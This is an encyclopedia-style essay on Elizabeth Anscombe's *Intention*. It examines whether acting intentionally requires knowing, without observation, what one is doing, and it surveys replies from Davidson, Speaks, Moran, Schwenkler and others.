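# Anscombe on Intention and Whether Acting Intentionally Requires Knowing What One Is Doing

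## Intentional action and the question "Why?"

In the philosophy of action, an intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, rather than something that happens to them or that they do unawares. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and know it without observing themselves. This seems obvious for a man sawing a plank but much less obvious for someone attempting something they may well fail at, and philosophers have been arguing about it for nearly seventy years.

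Anscombe (1919–2001) studied with Ludwig Wittgenstein, became his chief English translator, and later held his old chair at Cambridge. She wrote *Intention* after a political quarrel over Harry Truman. In 1956 Oxford, where she then taught, decided to give him an honorary degree, and she publicly opposed it, arguing that he had murdered the civilians of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some defended Truman by saying that he had killed nobody, since he had only signed a piece of paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she came to think that people who said this didn't understand what an action is, since in moving a hand someone may intentionally be bringing about deaths.

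Since the 1960s, most readers have taken *Intention* to be a sketch of a theory of action that left the technical detail for others to supply. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, thinks this is a mistake, and that Anscombe meant only to describe accurately how we use a concept that moral philosophers had lost sight of. Counterexamples matter on either reading, because a description of a concept can also be wrong.

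### Three uses of "intention"

Anscombe began from three uses of the word "intention". Someone who says "I am going to take a walk" expresses an intention for the future. Someone who leaves a room to fetch a friend acts with a further intention. And someone may jump intentionally, rather than because a noise startled them. Anscombe found it implausible that the word simply has three meanings, the way "bank" has two, so something ought to unite these uses, though it is hard to say what.

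Anscombe said that an account of intention should look first at what a person actually does. By Wiseman's count, 46 of the 52 sections of *Intention* concern what sets intentional actions apart. An account could instead start with intentions for the future. A person can decide to do something and never do it, yet the intention still seems complete in their mind. This makes it easy to conclude that intentions are states of mind, and that an action is intentional when such a state produces it.

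Anscombe's decision to start with action raises a problem, which the American philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in the 1970s. Suppose I intend to write a book review but have not yet opened the book. There is no action for the intention to belong to. Davidson concluded that intending must be a state of mind, and that the same state is presumably present when people act. Some of Anscombe's followers, including Michael Thompson, reply that the reviewer is already in the process of writing the review, though not very far along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) applies this reply to a harder case, a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow afternoon, which requires no preparation. It is hard to see in what sense someone with this plan has already begun to carry it out.

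### Which "Why?"

Anscombe proposes that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives the agent's reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, gives everyday examples of this and other senses. If I tell you that the cafeteria is serving french fries and you ask why I think so, I can cite the sign, which is evidence. If the lights go out and you ask why, I can cite a blown fuse, which is a cause. If a man walks out of a lecture and you ask why, the answer may be that he needed more coffee, which is his reason.

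As a definition this goes in a circle, and Anscombe knew it. To ask which sense of "Why?" she had in mind is the same as asking what a reason for acting is. Nor can one separate reasons from causes by saying that reasons look forward and causes look back. Someone who knocked a cup off a table may explain that a face at the window made them jump, and someone who killed a man may explain that he had killed their father. Both answers mention the past, but only the killer has given a reason. So she came at the sense indirectly, by sorting the answers people give into those that accept the question and those that refuse it. (In the first edition she offered to "justify" her account this way. For the edition of 1963 she changed the word to "clarify", which *Anscombe's Intentions*, a comparison of the editions, treats as a considerable retreat.)

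The refusal that matters most for what follows is "I was not aware I was doing that". A person who sincerely says this rejects the question, because they had no reason for doing something they did not know they were doing. The reply is not always believable. In a passage reprinted in *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, a man sawing a plank says he didn't know he was sawing a plank, and his hearer has to guess what he could mean, perhaps that he had never learned the word "plank".

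A person also refuses the question by saying that they merely noticed what they were doing, as one might notice one's foot tapping. Nor does the question apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk of the body that sometimes comes as one falls asleep. The sleeper knows about the jerk without observing it, but doesn't know its cause in that way. The startled person with the cup is a harder case, because they can say immediately what made them jump. Anscombe called this "mental causality" and needed further tests to distinguish it from reasons. Revenge counts as a reason because the avenger thinks of the past event as a harm and of the killing as harm in return, whereas someone who jumps at a face is not returning a harm. She admitted that the distinction is sometimes unclear, as in "I put it down because he told me to," which could give either a reason or a mental cause.

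Among the answers that accept the question, some name a goal ("to end the war"), some cast the action in a certain light ("out of curiosity"), and some cite a past wrong or kindness. Anscombe also included "for no particular reason". She compared it to saying "none" when asked how much money one has in one's pocket, which answers the question rather than showing it to be out of place. So a person who doodles during a phone call for no particular reason is doodling intentionally. But she held that this answer does not always make sense, since we may fail to understand the person who gives it, and that if nobody ever gave any other answer, neither the question nor intentional action would exist.

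### The man at the pump

A man who is sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise, yet know only that he is sawing a plank. These are all descriptions of the same action. Anscombe concluded that an action is intentional only *under a description*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) illustrates the point with Oedipus, whose single blow was intentional under the description "striking a man" but unintentional under the description "striking his father".

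Her own main example is more elaborate. A man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has contaminated the source with a slow poison that nobody will detect until it is too late to treat. The people who live in the house with their families run a powerful state, are exterminating the Jews, and may be planning a world war. The poisoner reckons that better men will take over once they are dead, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump.

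Now ask the man why he is moving his arm up and down. He is operating the pump. Why is he doing that? To replenish the water supply. And why that? To poison the inhabitants. Each "Why?" brings out a wider description of what he is doing, one that takes in more of the surroundings and more of what comes of it:

- A: moving his arm up and down
- B: operating the pump
- C: replenishing the house's water supply
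- D: poisoning the inhabitants

Many other things are true of the man at the pump at the same time. Muscles in his arm are contracting, the shadow of his arm on a rockery looks like a face from one spot, and the pump is clicking out a rhythm. If someone asks him why he is beating out that rhythm, he will say he didn't realise he was, so the action is not intentional under that description.

The series from A to D partly unites the three uses of "intention". Each description after A gives an intention the man has in doing what the previous one describes, and D gives the intention with which he does all the rest. So "with what intention?" and "is it intentional?" are questions about the same order. If he adds that he wants good men in power, he is no longer describing anything that is happening now, and his answer expresses only a further intention. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy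 points out that this order is also the reverse of the one he would follow if he reasoned from his end to the means.

Anscombe held that the man is doing one thing, which has four descriptions. She saw a difficulty in this view, since it is hard to say *when* he poisons people who will fall ill long after he has gone home. A long dispute followed over how to count actions. She seems to have had little patience with it, and Wiseman quotes her later remark that the point about many descriptions "isn't a philosophical thesis at all". We can ask whether an agent knows what they are doing without settling how many actions there are, provided we always say under which description they are supposed to know it.

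### Results that the agent foresees but does not want

In a variant of the story, the man knows that the water is poisoned but has no part in the plot. When someone challenges him, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Is he poisoning the inhabitants intentionally?

By Anscombe's test, the man pumping the poisoned water is not poisoning the household intentionally, because his answer to "Why?" is not of the kind that marks an action as intentional. He knows about the poisoning, but it is no part of his purpose in pumping. The Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick had held the opposite, that people intend every consequence they foresee. Gilbert Harman and Michael Bratman take a view in between, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention adopts. On this view, a man who carries on pumping after he learns of the poison does poison the household intentionally,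 although he does not *intend* to. That probably fits the way many people would talk about him, but if someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do it, it is harder to say what the uses of "intention" have in common.

Anscombe thought the distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee mattered a good deal to ethics. A doctor who gives a dying patient a drug for terrible pain, knowing that it will shorten the patient's life, need not be a murderer, but someone who bombs a city to force a surrender has chosen the deaths as the means. She scorned the idea that the bomber could escape guilt by an inner "direction of intention", telling himself that the deaths are accidental. Yet the man at the pump seems to be excused on his own say-so, a worry she raised herself. Part of an answer lies in her remark that anyone who does one thing in order to bring about another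 must treat the news that it won't work as a threat to their having that intention. A conspirator who learns that the poison is harmless no longer has a reason to pump, while a man who is only doing his job will carry on as before.

### The causal theory

Davidson adopted the idea that one action has many descriptions. In his example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unwittingly alerts a burglar, all in one action, which is intentional only under the first two descriptions. But he differed from Anscombe on what makes an action intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, he held in 1963 that we explain an action by citing a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that this pair also causes the action. In one example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut, though he also wants a cream soda and believes that Gus sells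 it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but only the desire for a haircut explains it. Davidson argued that the difference must be that this desire caused him to go. Later versions of the account, including Davidson's own, count intentions among the causes. All these versions hold that an intentional action is behaviour that mental states cause in the right way.

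Causal theorists add "in the right way" because of cases like Davidson's climber, who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, he knows that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, yet he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this *deviant causation*. Some causal theorists reply that the intention must cause the movement directly. Others say that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances, so that the climber's hands would have moved differently if the rope had been stickier, or that the agent must guide the movement throughout. Anscombe thought the problem hopeless, and denied that the relation between an intention and its execution is causal.

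### The knowledge requirement

The causal formula does not include knowledge. A causal theorist may believe that people usually know what they are doing, but would have to add knowledge as a further condition. Anscombe's account includes it from the start, because the question "Why?" does not apply if the agent can truly say "I was not aware I was doing that." The *knowledge requirement* is the claim that one does something intentionally only if one knows that one is doing it. This does not imply that everything one knowingly does is intentional. The man who is just doing his job knows that he is poisoning the household, but whether he does so intentionally is still open to dispute.

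Speaks tests the requirement with the example of a professor who tells a student that their comment is the stupidest he has ever heard, and who has no idea that this is rude. We are inclined to say that he was rude intentionally, which would make him a counterexample. Speaks suggests that we are inclined to say this because we want to blame him, and that we can blame people for what they should have known they were doing. That seems right, and the wish to blame someone could affect our judgment about intention in other cases too.

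Another of Speaks's examples shows that it also matters how the agent knows what she is doing. A patient in physical therapy watches in a mirror as a machine moves her arm in circles. She knows that her arm is going round, so she can't say she was unaware of it, but she is not moving it intentionally. Speaks infers that, for Anscombe, the agent must know what they are doing *without observation*, which means roughly without finding it out by perception or from evidence.

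The question whether acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing is separate from the question whether that knowledge must be non-observational. Someone might hold that the man at the pump must know that he is pumping, but that he knows it because he can see the handle and feel it move. Someone else might agree with Davidson that a man can intentionally make ten carbon copies without knowing that he is making them, and still grant that people who do know what they are doing usually know it without observation.

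## Knowledge without observation

Anscombe introduced the phrase "knowledge without observation" in section 8 of *Intention* to set aside involuntary movements. She could not use the word "involuntary" to do this, because it belongs to the group of concepts she was trying to explain. She pointed instead to a class of things that are true of a person and that the person knows without observing them. Her first example was the position of one's limbs. People with their eyes shut can usually say at once whether their knee is bent, although nothing shows them its position.

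Anscombe explained "knowledge without observation" by saying what observation involves. She wrote that we can speak of observing something where there are "separately describable sensations" and having them is in some sense our criterion for saying what we say. A man who could tell that his knee was bent only by a tingle in it would be observing his knee. People normally know that their knee is bent without relying on a tingle or anything else. Knowledge without observation is therefore knowledge that a person does not get by perceiving the thing known or by inferring it from evidence.

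### Crossed legs

David Braybrooke thought that people clearly do use sensations to tell how their limbs are positioned. When my legs are crossed, I feel weight and pressure in the lower leg and resistance in the upper one, and he took these feelings to be my clues that they are crossed. In a 1962 reply, which appears in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, Anscombe said that she should also have spoken of "knowledge without clues". Suppose the legs cross only at the calves and do not touch. Most people don't know what sensations to expect in that position until they try it, so they can't be using those sensations to tell that they are in it. Even when the legs do touch, the pressure could come from some other object. To treat it as a sign of crossed legs, I would already have to know that one leg was pressing on the other.

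Anscombe held that we may need sensation to know how our limbs lie, even though we do not read their position off from it. She allowed that people with an anaesthetised leg might be unable to tell whether it was bent without looking or feeling it with a hand, and something like this does happen to patients who lose bodily feeling.

Anscombe thought a sensation could be evidence for a fact only if we could describe it without repeating that fact. We can describe the sensation of going down in a lift as a sudden lightness and a feeling that one's stomach is lurching upwards, so in principle we could use it as a sign that the lift is going down. But if we try to describe "the sensation of sitting cross-legged", we just say "sitting cross-legged" again, so it gives us no evidence that our legs are crossed. When Anscombe tried to describe the sensation of the reflex kick that follows a tap on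 the knee, she noticed a feeling that began behind the knee and ran a little way down the back of the leg, rather like an electric current in the muscle. This was news to her, though she would have said all along that she knew what a reflex kick felt like.

These arguments work well against the view that we *infer* the position of our limbs. They are less effective against the view that bodily awareness is a sense of its own, through which we perceive directly where our legs are, just as we see where a chair is. We don't normally work out where the chair is from patches of colour. Anscombe would answer that sight has contents we can describe separately, such as a blue expanse, whereas someone who is wrong about their leg may just have believed "off my own bat" that it was bent. Yet she admitted that such a person will naturally say "it felt just as if my leg was bent", and it is not obvious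 why this differs so much from saying that something looked blue.

### Knowing and being able to say

Anscombe held that I can know that my knee is bent without observing it. She called this knowledge, and not just an ability to describe my knee, because I can be wrong. Knowing that one's knee is bent differs from merely thinking that one knows it, and somebody else can look and see which it is. She thought pain was different. If a man complains that his foot is very sore while nursing his hand, we wonder what he can mean rather than telling him that he has mistaken the place of the pain. So she held that people can *say* where they feel pain but, strictly, do not know it.

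Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, traces nearly every step of Anscombe's discussion to Wittgenstein's late writings. Wittgenstein let his index finger swing gently to and fro and noticed that he hardly felt anything, yet could describe the movement exactly. He suggested that knowing how the finger was moving only meant being able to describe it. He also thought it wrong to say "I know where I am feeling pain", but right to say "I know where you touched my arm". Anscombe herself came up with the phrase "without observation" and applied it to intentional action.

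This ancestry affects what we can reasonably ask of Anscombe. Many philosophers assume that knowledge is justified true belief, so they ask what justifies my belief about my knee. Teichman replies that nothing does, and that the question "How do you know?" doesn't apply here. A critic could take that as a reason to doubt that it is knowledge. Wiseman puts it more modestly in *What am I and What am I doing?*, saying that we speak of knowledge without observation when people exercise an ability to say how things are with them, when they do so without using their senses, and when others can check what they say.

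### What belongs to the class

The class of things known without observation includes bodily positions and some bodily movements, such as the jerk on falling asleep and the reflex kick. It also includes mental causes, such as the bang that made someone jump, though the person had to hear the bang. Whatever people do intentionally belongs to the class too. The movements of the gut do not, because people don't ordinarily know about them at all.

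The things a person knows without observation are a mixed collection, and Wiseman thinks Anscombe never meant them to be anything else. They have in common only that the person does not rely on the senses to know them, and they may depend on quite different abilities. A baby can't yet say how its limbs are arranged, a toddler is learning to, and a child who can play "Heads, Shoulders, Knees and Toes" has largely learned. Being able to say that one is replenishing a water supply is a further ability. It usually depends on control of one's body, but a person without that control could still get things done by giving orders, and could say what they were doing.

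Speaks considers the suggestion that intentional actions differ from other things known without observation because the person acting also knows without observation why he is doing them. He objects that a dizzy man may feel himself falling, and feel the dizziness making him fall, without falling intentionally. Anscombe could reply that the dizziness is a cause of the fall and not the man's reason for falling. That seems right, but it means that she still needs the question "Why?" to pick out intentional actions, because she can't do so just by how people know about them.

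Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*, finds a deeper difference between knowing the position of one's limbs and knowing what one is doing. My awareness that my legs are crossed does not make them crossed, and they could be crossed without my knowing it. But if I did not know that I was painting a wall, I would not be painting it intentionally. He therefore thinks the example of limbs is a poor guide to knowledge of action, which Anscombe later describes as "the cause of what it understands".

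### Opening the window

Knowing the position of one's limbs is also a poor guide to knowing what one is doing because actions often involve things outside the body. Suppose someone asks what I'm doing and I answer, "Opening the window." Anscombe counted this answer as knowledge because it is true, which requires that the movements of the speaker's body are opening the window. A man who says that he is painting a wall yellow is likewise making a claim about the wall. It is fairly easy to accept that he knows without looking that his arm is going up and down, but people surely find out what colour a wall is turning by looking at it. Anscombe nevertheless stated her view bluntly in the table of contents of *Intention*: "I can say what I am doing without looking to see."

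Her initial reply concerns the beliefs on which people act. Wiseman illustrates it with a voter who believes that today is Thursday and that people who go to the library on Thursday can vote. The voter's plan depends on these beliefs, which she may have acquired by observation or from other people. If they are true and she goes to the library to vote, she is casting her vote intentionally, and she can say so without also having to observe herself doing it.

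As it stands, this is too permissive. Anscombe said the beliefs could rest on hearsay, superstition or nothing at all, so long as they were correct. A voter who merely guessed it was Thursday would then know that she was casting her vote, although most of us would say she was lucky. A defender could require the agent to *know* the facts on which the plan depends. This is more plausible, but it makes knowledge of one's actions depend indirectly on observation, even if one doesn't observe the actions themselves.

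A simpler proposal divides the action in two. The painter knows directly what he intends, and perhaps how his arm is moving, and learns by looking that the wall is turning yellow. Speaks says people find this tempting because it seems to explain the difference between raising one's arm and one's arm merely going up, and because it removes the puzzle of how anybody could know about a wall without observing it.

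Anscombe thought the proposal split one action into two objects of knowledge, an intention inside the agent and an event outside. The yellow wall would then be a result that the painter willed and now saw come about. She called this "a mad account", because the only sense she could give to willing such a result was staring at an object and willing it to move, and nobody paints a wall like that. There is also no good place to divide the action. If the wall is too remote for the painter to know about directly, his arm may be as well, since arms sometimes fail to move. The contractions of his muscles are no better, because he knows hardly anything about them. Speaks mentions people who swim the butterfly or ride a bicycle with little idea of how they do it. As Anscombe wrote, the only description I clearly know of what I am doing "may be of something that is ...".

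Moran points out a weakness in this argument. We can know the position of our legs both by looking and without looking, but each leg still has only one position. So two ways of knowing do not require two things known. A more careful version of the proposal is therefore possible, on which the painter knows a single fact, that he is painting the wall yellow, partly through his intention and partly by sight. Anscombe's objection still seems to succeed against anyone who says that the intention is all the painter really does, or all he really knows about.

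### "I do what happens"

Anscombe's alternative formula was "I do what happens", though she reported that everyone who heard it found it paradoxical. It means that when the description of what is happening is the one I would give of what I am doing, my doing it and its happening are the same thing. An onlooker says of Wiseman's voter, "She is casting her vote," and the voter says, "I am casting my vote." Both are describing the same event, and the voter knows about it without observing it.

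Someone might also try to protect the agent's knowledge by saying that, in the intentional sense, I "do" whatever I think I am doing. If I think I'm moving my toe and it stays still, I have still "moved my toe" in this sense, so I can't be mistaken. Whether the toe actually moves then depends on the world. Anscombe found a similar thought in the *Tractatus*, where Wittgenstein wrote that even if everything we wished for happened, this would only be a favour of fate.

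Anscombe rejected this because it leaves the intention as the only thing sure to occur, and then we can't say what its occurring amounts to. Perhaps I form the intention by saying some words to myself. But saying words is also something I do intentionally, and nothing guarantees that I say the ones I meant. If the intention doesn't consist in words, she asked, "what is its vehicle?" Many philosophers today would answer that it is a state of the brain, which Speaks notes she did not consider. That would give the intention a vehicle, but it wouldn't make the view any more attractive. If I "do" whatever I think I'm doing, there is no difference between knowing what I am doing and merely thinking that I know, and by Anscombe's own test we should then stop calling it knowledge.

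Anscombe's readers disagree about how far she avoided this view herself. Teichman describes a diner who means to eat beef but eats ostrich by mistake. On Teichman's reading, the diner has the special kind of knowledge that he is eating beef, and his mistake lies in how he carried out his intention. Teichman insists that such failures must be rare, since otherwise there would be no practice of saying what one is doing. John McDowell, whom Özaltun quotes, holds that a statement of what one is doing can express this knowledge only if it is true of what is actually happening. By that standard, the diner doesn't know that he is eating beef. McDowell's reading fits Anscombe's window example much better. She counted the answer "Opening the window" as knowledge because the window was in fact being opened, whereas the diner is not eating beef.

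Anscombe later connected this kind of knowledge with the word "I". In "The First Person", a 1974 lecture, she imagined people who each have a different letter on their back, which others use to name them, and the letter "A" on their wrist, which they all use to report on themselves. They find out what "A" is doing by observation, and they may mistake someone else's wrist for their own. People who say "I" don't pick themselves out in this way. Someone floating in a tank, numb and unable to see, can still think "I won't let this happen again!" Anscombe argued that if "I" referred to anything, it would have to refer to a bodiless mind of the sort Descartes believed in, and she concluded that it doesn't refer at all. Wiseman holds that we can't understand "I do what happens" without this conclusion, because people who say what they are doing are not first identifying a person and then describing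 them. But the conclusion doesn't seem necessary to explain this. Perhaps "I" simply refers to whoever says it, in which case speakers don't need to identify themselves by observation. Anscombe accepted that what someone says of themselves using "I" is true just when it is true of that person, but replied that the same rule holds for "A". Her reply shows that the rule leaves out something special about "I", but not that "I" fails to refer.

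### What the eyes are for

Anscombe suggested that observation aids everything we do intentionally in the way that the eyes aid writing. If I write something with my eyes shut, I can say what I am writing, and it will almost always appear on the paper. My eyes help me keep the writing legible, and they would show me if the pen had run dry or I had gone over the edge of the page, but I don't learn from them what I am writing.

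The example of writing favours Anscombe, because writers choose their words and don't have to read them to find out what they are. But with my eyes shut I may be unable to tell whether my pen has ink. If the pen is full and has always worked, it seems fair to say that I know I am writing a letter. But if it is full and has been failing all morning, it does not seem fair to say this until I open my eyes and see ink on the page. In the second case, looking not only helps me to write well but also gives me a right to say that I am writing, which I didn't have before. Anscombe might reply that looking gives me an onlooker's knowledge, which anybody in the room could share. But then it is unclear whether, before I looked, I had any knowledge of the letter at all, or only of what I was trying to write.

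Early critics pressed this point. O. R. Jones (1960) was among those who thought that a statement such as "I am writing on the blackboard" depends on observational evidence, and that people who cannot look must rely on past experience and inference. Knowing how to write doesn't help, on this view, because people can know how to do something without knowing that they are doing it now. The first objection confuses how others can check a statement with how the speaker came to be able to make it. Anscombe always accepted that observation could prove the agent wrong. The objection about know-how is harder to answer. She could say that the writer is *using* the skill and doesn't merely have it, but a critic will ask how the writer knows that the skill is working this time.

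Keith Donnellan proposed a middle position in 1963, holding that agents are directly aware of what they intend, that they observe the results, and that knowing what one is doing combines the two. This is close to the proposal Anscombe called mad, but it avoids much of her criticism because it need not imply that the agent "really" does only the inner part. It has more trouble with the person who writes with closed eyes and a reliable pen. They observe very little of the result, yet it would be odd to say that they know only what they intend to write.

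More recently, Hanna Pickard has argued that agents know what they are doing through the body sense, our awareness from the inside of where our limbs are and how they are moving. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, explains that on this account the knowledge is a kind of perception, though agents don't infer it from sensations. Pickard takes it as given that our knowledge of our actions is almost perfectly simultaneous with them. Newstead objects that feedback from the muscles takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, whereas a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she begins. This objection is not very strong, because knowing what one is going to write is not the same as knowing that one is writing it, and a delay of 50 milliseconds is hardly noticeable. Newstead's better objection is that through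 the body sense I may know that my arm is moving from side to side, but not that I am painting a wall yellow, and people usually know their actions under descriptions of the second kind.

Sight, unlike the body sense, can show us where the objects we act on are. John Gibbons and Thor Grünbaum have both argued that perception of the world helps to justify our beliefs about what we are doing. Grünbaum is concerned with actions directed at objects, such as reaching for a cup. People use their eyes to guide their hand in such actions, and he thinks that what they see can justify their belief about what they are doing without any inference. A follower of Anscombe may say that sight merely enables them to act. But seeing that the cup is where I am reaching seems to give me a reason to believe that I am reaching for a cup, as well as helping me to do it.

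John Schwenkler, who has written a guide to *Intention*, accepts that knowledge of our actions can't be independent of the senses. He thinks it is special because the painter's awareness of what he is doing helps to bring the painting about. Someone watching from the doorway may see just as clearly that the wall is turning yellow, but the watcher's knowledge doesn't help to make it yellow.

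## Practical knowledge and speculative knowledge

Anscombe used the term *practical knowledge* for what a painter has when he knows without observation that he is painting a wall yellow. The phrase "without observation" describes only how he does not find this out. She contrasted practical knowledge with *speculative knowledge*, which is "derived from the objects known", as when someone learns the colour of the wall by looking at it. She thought modern philosophers had forgotten any other kind, and complained of their "incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge".

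### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe imagines a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. If the shopper's list says "butter" but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. He would correct it by going back for butter, and it would be absurd to change the list instead. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's notes, and he corrects it by changing them. The shopper's list bears the same relation to what he buys whether he wrote it himself, as an expression of intention, or his wife gave it to him as an order.

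People can also fail to do what they tell themselves they are doing. A man says to himself, "Now I press Button A," and presses Button B. What he said is false, but we would tell him that he had pressed the wrong button, not that he had described his action badly. Anscombe used an ancient phrase to describe such cases, "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment". (She credited it to Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus, but Lucy Campbell notes that scholars dispute who wrote the treatise it comes from and that Anscombe's attribution is unusual.) Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, gives the example of someone who says they will visit a friend, gets lost and never arrives. Nobody accuses the person of lying. Their friends say that they should have taken a map, and the person, given the day again, would say the same thing but act differently.

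Some failures are less clearly failures of performance. The man at the pump may have picked the wrong pump because he mistakenly believes it supplies the house he is interested in. This ordinary mistake of judgment leads him to do the wrong thing. Or he may have picked the right pump without knowing that there is a hole in the pipe round the corner. It seems harsh to call this his mistake at all, though Anscombe says that his statement that he is replenishing the water supply is not true.

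Philosophers now usually say that the two lists differ in *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire or an intention. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the phrase to explain the example, but Anscombe did not use it. Campbell traces it to John Searle, who turned Anscombe's two kinds of mistake into a metaphor. Campbell thinks the metaphor is misleading about desires and intentions as well as about Anscombe.

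The metaphor of direction of fit can make practical knowledge look impossible. According to Newstead, many philosophers hold that all knowledge has to fit the world, so anything with the opposite direction of fit can't be knowledge. The shopping list gives them some support, since a man with "butter" on his list and margarine in his hand does not know that he is buying butter. The example explains how a thought can set the standard for what someone does, but it doesn't by itself explain how such a thought could amount to *knowing* what they do.

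### Reasoning from end to means

Anscombe held that nobody could understand practical knowledge without first understanding practical reasoning, and she spent twelve sections of *Intention* on it. Practical reasoning starts from something a person wants but cannot immediately do or get, and works out how to get it. In the proper case, its conclusion is an action "whose point is shewn by the premises". Its subject matter does not make it practical, as Anscombe illustrated with a syllogism about mince pies.

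In *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* (2015), John Schwenkler describes Vashti, who moves her hand to crack an egg, cracks the egg to make a soufflé, and makes the soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. She knows that she is doing each of these things and what she is doing each one for. Someone else could move in the same way to make an omelette, or to make lunch. Frey (2023) goes further, holding that knowing what one is doing is the same as knowing the supposed good of doing it. Vashti's knowledge that she is cracking an egg would then include her understanding of it as a way of feeding her daughter.

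Newstead applies the idea to the reasoning that people often attribute to Truman, though Anscombe did not see him this way. On this account, Truman wanted to end the war quickly with an American victory. He had to make Japan surrender, only devastating force would do it, and the atomic bomb was the most devastating effective force he had, so he concluded that he would drop it. The reasoning supplies the descriptions under which the action is intentional. If Truman had not reasoned that the bomb would end the war quickly, he would not have been intentionally ending the war quickly, even if the bomb had in fact done so.

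It is less clear that reasoning can supply knowledge that the action is taking place. Newstead admits that when Truman made his decision, he knew, strictly speaking, only that he would drop the bomb if nothing prevented him. She adds that having a motivating reason to do something is reliably connected with doing it, so an agent's awareness of the reason is good, though fallible, evidence of what they will do. But an agent who relied on this evidence would be inferring their action from a fact about themselves, whereas on Anscombe's account the agent does not need evidence.

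People can also be wrong about their reasons. Newstead discusses work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose subjects chose between identical goods and praised the quality of the one they had picked, though they seem to have picked it because of its position. She replies that in ordinary cases, such as brushing one's teeth, people do know their intentions. The subjects' error was also limited, since they knew that they were picking the article on the right and were wrong only about why.

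Another worry is that we seldom deliberate before we act, though Anscombe did not think we had to. For her, the practical syllogism sets out an order of means and ends that is present in the action itself, whether or not the agent thought about it beforehand. Newstead allows practical reasoning to include picturing how to tilt a table to get it through a door, an example she takes from Johannes Roessler. But someone who doodles for no particular reason has not reasoned at all, and Anscombe counted doodling as intentional. Campbell concludes that practical reasoning can't fully explain why people have practical knowledge of whatever they do intentionally.

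### "The cause of what it understands"

Anscombe described practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", a formula she took from Thomas Aquinas. She seldom mentioned such borrowings. Her daughter Mary Geach recalled her saying that people became prejudiced when she told them a thought came from Aquinas.

Aquinas applied the formula to God. He thought that a knower normally receives something from the thing known, but that God can't receive anything because he depends on nothing outside himself. He concluded that God knows created things as their maker, by knowing what he has the power to make. Augustine had already written that creatures exist because God knows them, and not the other way round. Aquinas compared God to an architect, whose knowledge is the standard for the house, whereas visitors' knowledge is judged against the house itself. The architect is much like the shopper,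 and the visitors are much like the detective. Schwenkler is sure that Anscombe knew Aquinas's passage.

On Schwenkler's account, Aquinas asked three things about a piece of knowledge: whether it concerns something the knower can bring about, whether the knower is considering how to bring it about, and whether they are considering this in order to do it. Vashti might explain to her daughter how to make a soufflé, just to show that it is too much work and they will be having cereal. She is thinking about how to do something within her power, but not in order to do it. Similarly, a man who has been pushed down a bank might enjoy the slide and make no attempt to stop. He could stop, and he knows that he is sliding, but his knowledge is only speculative. Schwenkler therefore holds that knowledge of an action is practical only if the action is in the agent's power and the knowledge serves the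 end of carrying it out.

Anscombe calls such knowledge a *cause*, and Aristotle distinguished several kinds of cause. An *efficient* cause brings something about, as a sculptor produces a statue, whereas a *formal* cause makes something the kind of thing it is, as its shape makes a lump of bronze a statue. Newstead, Moran and Rosalind Hursthouse all think that Anscombe meant a formal cause. She wrote that the agent's knowledge of what he is doing "gives the descriptions" under which what happens is the execution of an intention, and that without this knowledge it would not be the execution of an intention.

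Anscombe compared actions with writing. A bag of apples would be there to weigh even if nobody had ever thought about weight. But chalk marks are a sentence only because they mean something, so there would be no sentences if nobody could ask what they meant. She thought that, likewise, there would be no human actions if nobody could ask "Why?" in the relevant sense. Newstead quotes Hursthouse, who recalled that as a student she found *Intention* misnamed, because it explained intentional action but left her wondering what an intention was. After years of rereading, she decided that the beauty of the account was that it removed the need to ask what an intention was. If the agent's understanding is the form of the action, no separate inner event has to cause the movement "in the right way", so the causal theorist's difficulty with the nervous climber does not arise.

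Kieran Setiya, in *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge* (2016), accepts the formal reading but restricts it. He reads Anscombe as applying Aquinas's formula only to cases of practical knowledge where what the agent knows is "formally the description of an executed intention".

One objection to a purely formal reading is that it seems to imply that practical knowledge makes no difference to how people act. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that the wind blows about and that say to themselves, "Now I'll go this way... now I'll go that way." Their thoughts always match their movements, but the leaves are not acting. Anscombe discussed the example early in *Intention* and said that the analogy with human beings would be bad if it meant that our movements would have been the same without the thoughts. Schwenkler takes this to show that practical knowledge must also affect how people move. If the shopper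 realises that he has picked up margarine, he will put it down and look for butter. A man who had picked up the packet just to see what it was would change his mind about what he was holding, but would have no reason to put it back.

Campbell denies that this makes practical knowledge simply an efficient cause on Anscombe's view. David Velleman has developed a theory of that kind, which belongs with other explanations of how agents know what they are doing. Nor is it enough for a thought to cause what it represents, since someone convinced that they are about to blush may blush because of that conviction without blushing intentionally.

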